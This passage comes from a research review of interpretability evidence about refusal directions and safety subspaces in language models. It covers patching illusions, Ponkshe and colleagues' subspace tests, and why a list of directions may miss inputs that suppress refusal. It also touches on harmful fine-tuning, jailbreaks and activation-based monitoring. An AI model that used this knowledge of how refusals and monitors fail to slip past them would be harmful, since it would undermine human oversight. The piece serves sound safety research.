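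The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the inert unit with the dormant one and leaves out h₃. A mild request with x = 1 has the activation (1, 0, 1), and a harmful one with x = 3 has (3, 0, 3). Copying the harmful request's value along v into the mild one adds (1, 1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 + 1 = 3, the same as for the harmful request. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output, but when both are patched along v, the inert unit supplies the difference between the prompts and the dormant unit turns it into an effect on the output.

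The same illusion appeared in GPT-2, on sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop just before the name of the person who receives it. The model completes these sentences using information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used optimization to find one direction for this information in the hidden units of one layer and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

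| What they patched | Inside the layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 percent | 123.6 percent |
| The direction found by optimization | 46.7 percent | 140.7 percent |
| That direction without its inert part | 13.5 percent | 127.5 percent |

Patching all the layer's hidden units slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the layer was not the normal source of the signal. Yet a single direction inside it seemed to carry nearly half the effect. Removing the part of that direction that does not affect the layer's output eliminated most of this effect, while the residual stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test. The layer has many such inert directions because its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect.

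To rule out this illusion for a refusal direction, researchers can remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero and repeat the intervention. They should also check that activations along the remaining part differ between ordinary prompts that the model refuses and ones that it answers, because activations along a dormant direction would not. If patching the whole component has no effect, the model is unlikely to normally use a direction inside it to refuse.

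A difference of means is less vulnerable to the illusion than a direction found by optimization. In the three-unit network, it points along (1, 0, 1), which includes the inert unit but excludes the dormant one because that unit has the same value in both groups. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions by optimization, so those directions need additional evidence. They provided some for one direction by finding text inputs that suppressed it and weakened refusals.

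In the three-unit example, which route counts as "normal" depends on how we describe the network, because rotating the hidden units gives an equally valid description in which v carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the example but not for GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the layer's hidden units with the residual stream, a separate part of the model.

Researchers can also find a plausible mechanism where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where classifiers, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it didn't correct for the number of tests.

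Searches for directions can also produce false positives. Testing 100 components at each of 32 layers makes 3,200 tests, and about 160 would pass at the 5 percent level by chance. Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of a result the method can produce without anything the model learned.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Some defenses assume that safety occupies a separate subspace, which developers could protect while a model learns new tasks. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

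They first applied SVD to the weight changes that alignment training had made to each base model, and treated the span of the k strongest directions as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight changes inside this subspace. In a second test, they fine-tuned on a mixture of math and harmful examples and removed the part inside the subspace. In both tests, a subspace specific to safety should affect harmfulness much more than math ability. As controls, they used k random directions from the same SVD and k directions from a random matrix.

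The candidate subspace contained no more of the weight changes, measured by squared size, than the controls did, but the part it contained had more effect on both math accuracy and harmfulness. In the second test, removing the candidate subspace lowered math accuracy faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training in general is effective along these directions and that they are not specific to safety.

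The results of the first test are less even than this conclusion suggests. In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. With half of the directions, the candidate subspace preserved 52 percent of this increase, against 21 to 25 percent for the controls. It preserved 60 percent of the gain in math accuracy, against 50 percent for the controls. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar pattern. The strongest alignment directions may therefore be partly specific to safety, though rounding makes the math figures imprecise and the removal test showed no such specificity.

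Ponkshe and colleagues also compared subspaces directly. For each set of weight changes, they took the fewest directions that held a chosen share of the total squared strength. If two sets have k₁ and k₂ directions, their overlap is

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between all pairs of directions) / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d. If alignment training and harmful training changed the same safety subspace in opposite ways, their changes should overlap strongly. Their changes did overlap more than chance, but in every model the changes from math training overlapped more with one of the two than the two overlapped with each other.

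Ponkshe and colleagues then applied the measure to activations, using 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. Activations from the two harmful collections didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the math prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

Overlap can't support that conclusion, because two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be separated by a flat boundary. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first two have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The third is about 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first two coordinates account for 99.5 percent of the average squared length. At a threshold of 99 percent, both groups therefore have the same two-dimensional subspace and an overlap of 1,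 even though the third coordinate separates them almost perfectly.

Including more directions doesn't help, because with all three, each subspace is the whole space. Moving the groups farther apart doesn't help either. If the third coordinate were 100 in one group and −100 in the other, it would be the strongest direction in both, but opposite vectors span the same line, so the overlap would still be 1.

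The overlap results are therefore evidence against a distinct subspace for safety, but not against a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Such directions can work well in practice, as when Pan and colleagues accurately predicted refusal from a single direction in later layers.

In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They accept that one direction can strongly affect refusal in a particular model, but argue against the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes only safety. The evidence mostly supports their argument, at least for subspaces found by SVD.

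### Why a list of directions may be incomplete

The hardest claim to support is that a list of directions includes everything that produces a behavior. Successful experiments on the listed directions can't establish this. Suppose a model refuses when a request's harmfulness, x, is above 1, unless another coordinate, t, is also above 1. If t is near zero for every prompt that researchers test, ablating x stops refusals and adding it causes them, so x looks like the whole mechanism. But an unusual input that raises t above 1 would prevent a refusal even when x is above 1.

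More testing can make such exceptions less likely but can't rule them out. If 1,000 independent prompts produce none, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but only for prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker will look for different ones. A stricter test replaces the part of the activation outside the listed directions with values from other prompts. If the behavior stays the same, the list is sufficient for the tested prompts, but a coordinate like t could still matter on others.

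Ablation can also miss a component that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite research on backup components, which become active only when researchers remove another component. Removing a component that has a backup may barely change the output, even if the model normally relies on that component.

Some major research teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. This was historically the aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,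 from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons are its understandable parts. Cammarata says researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that early examples of confusing neurons had mostly fixable causes. If this is right, researchers could work through a fixed list of neurons instead of searching for directions. They would still need to explain the remaining neurons and how all the neurons interact on untested inputs.

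| Claim | Evidence needed | Current standing |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant Axis can warn of harmful behavior | Better predictions on new conversations than the text alone allows | Moderate correlation with harm; better at clearing conversations than at flagging them |
| Activations can reveal altered safety training | Few misses and false alarms across many new models | Preliminary; 10 of 14 classified as expected, and one altered model passed both checks |
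| Capping reduces harmful responses | Success on new jailbreaks of several kinds | Supported for persona-based jailbreaks in two models |
| Steering changes only the intended behavior | Tests on a broad range of other behaviors | Contradicted; 22 to 33 side effects per vector on average |
| A refusal direction is part of the model's normal mechanism | The direction varies on ordinary prompts, its effect survives removal of inert parts, and later layers respond to it | Partly supported; how later layers use it remains unclear |
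| Safety has its own subspace | Changing the subspace affects safety but not other abilities | Mostly contradicted for subspaces found by SVD |
| A list of directions is complete | Proof that nothing outside the list matters on any input | Not established; finding more directions can't establish it |
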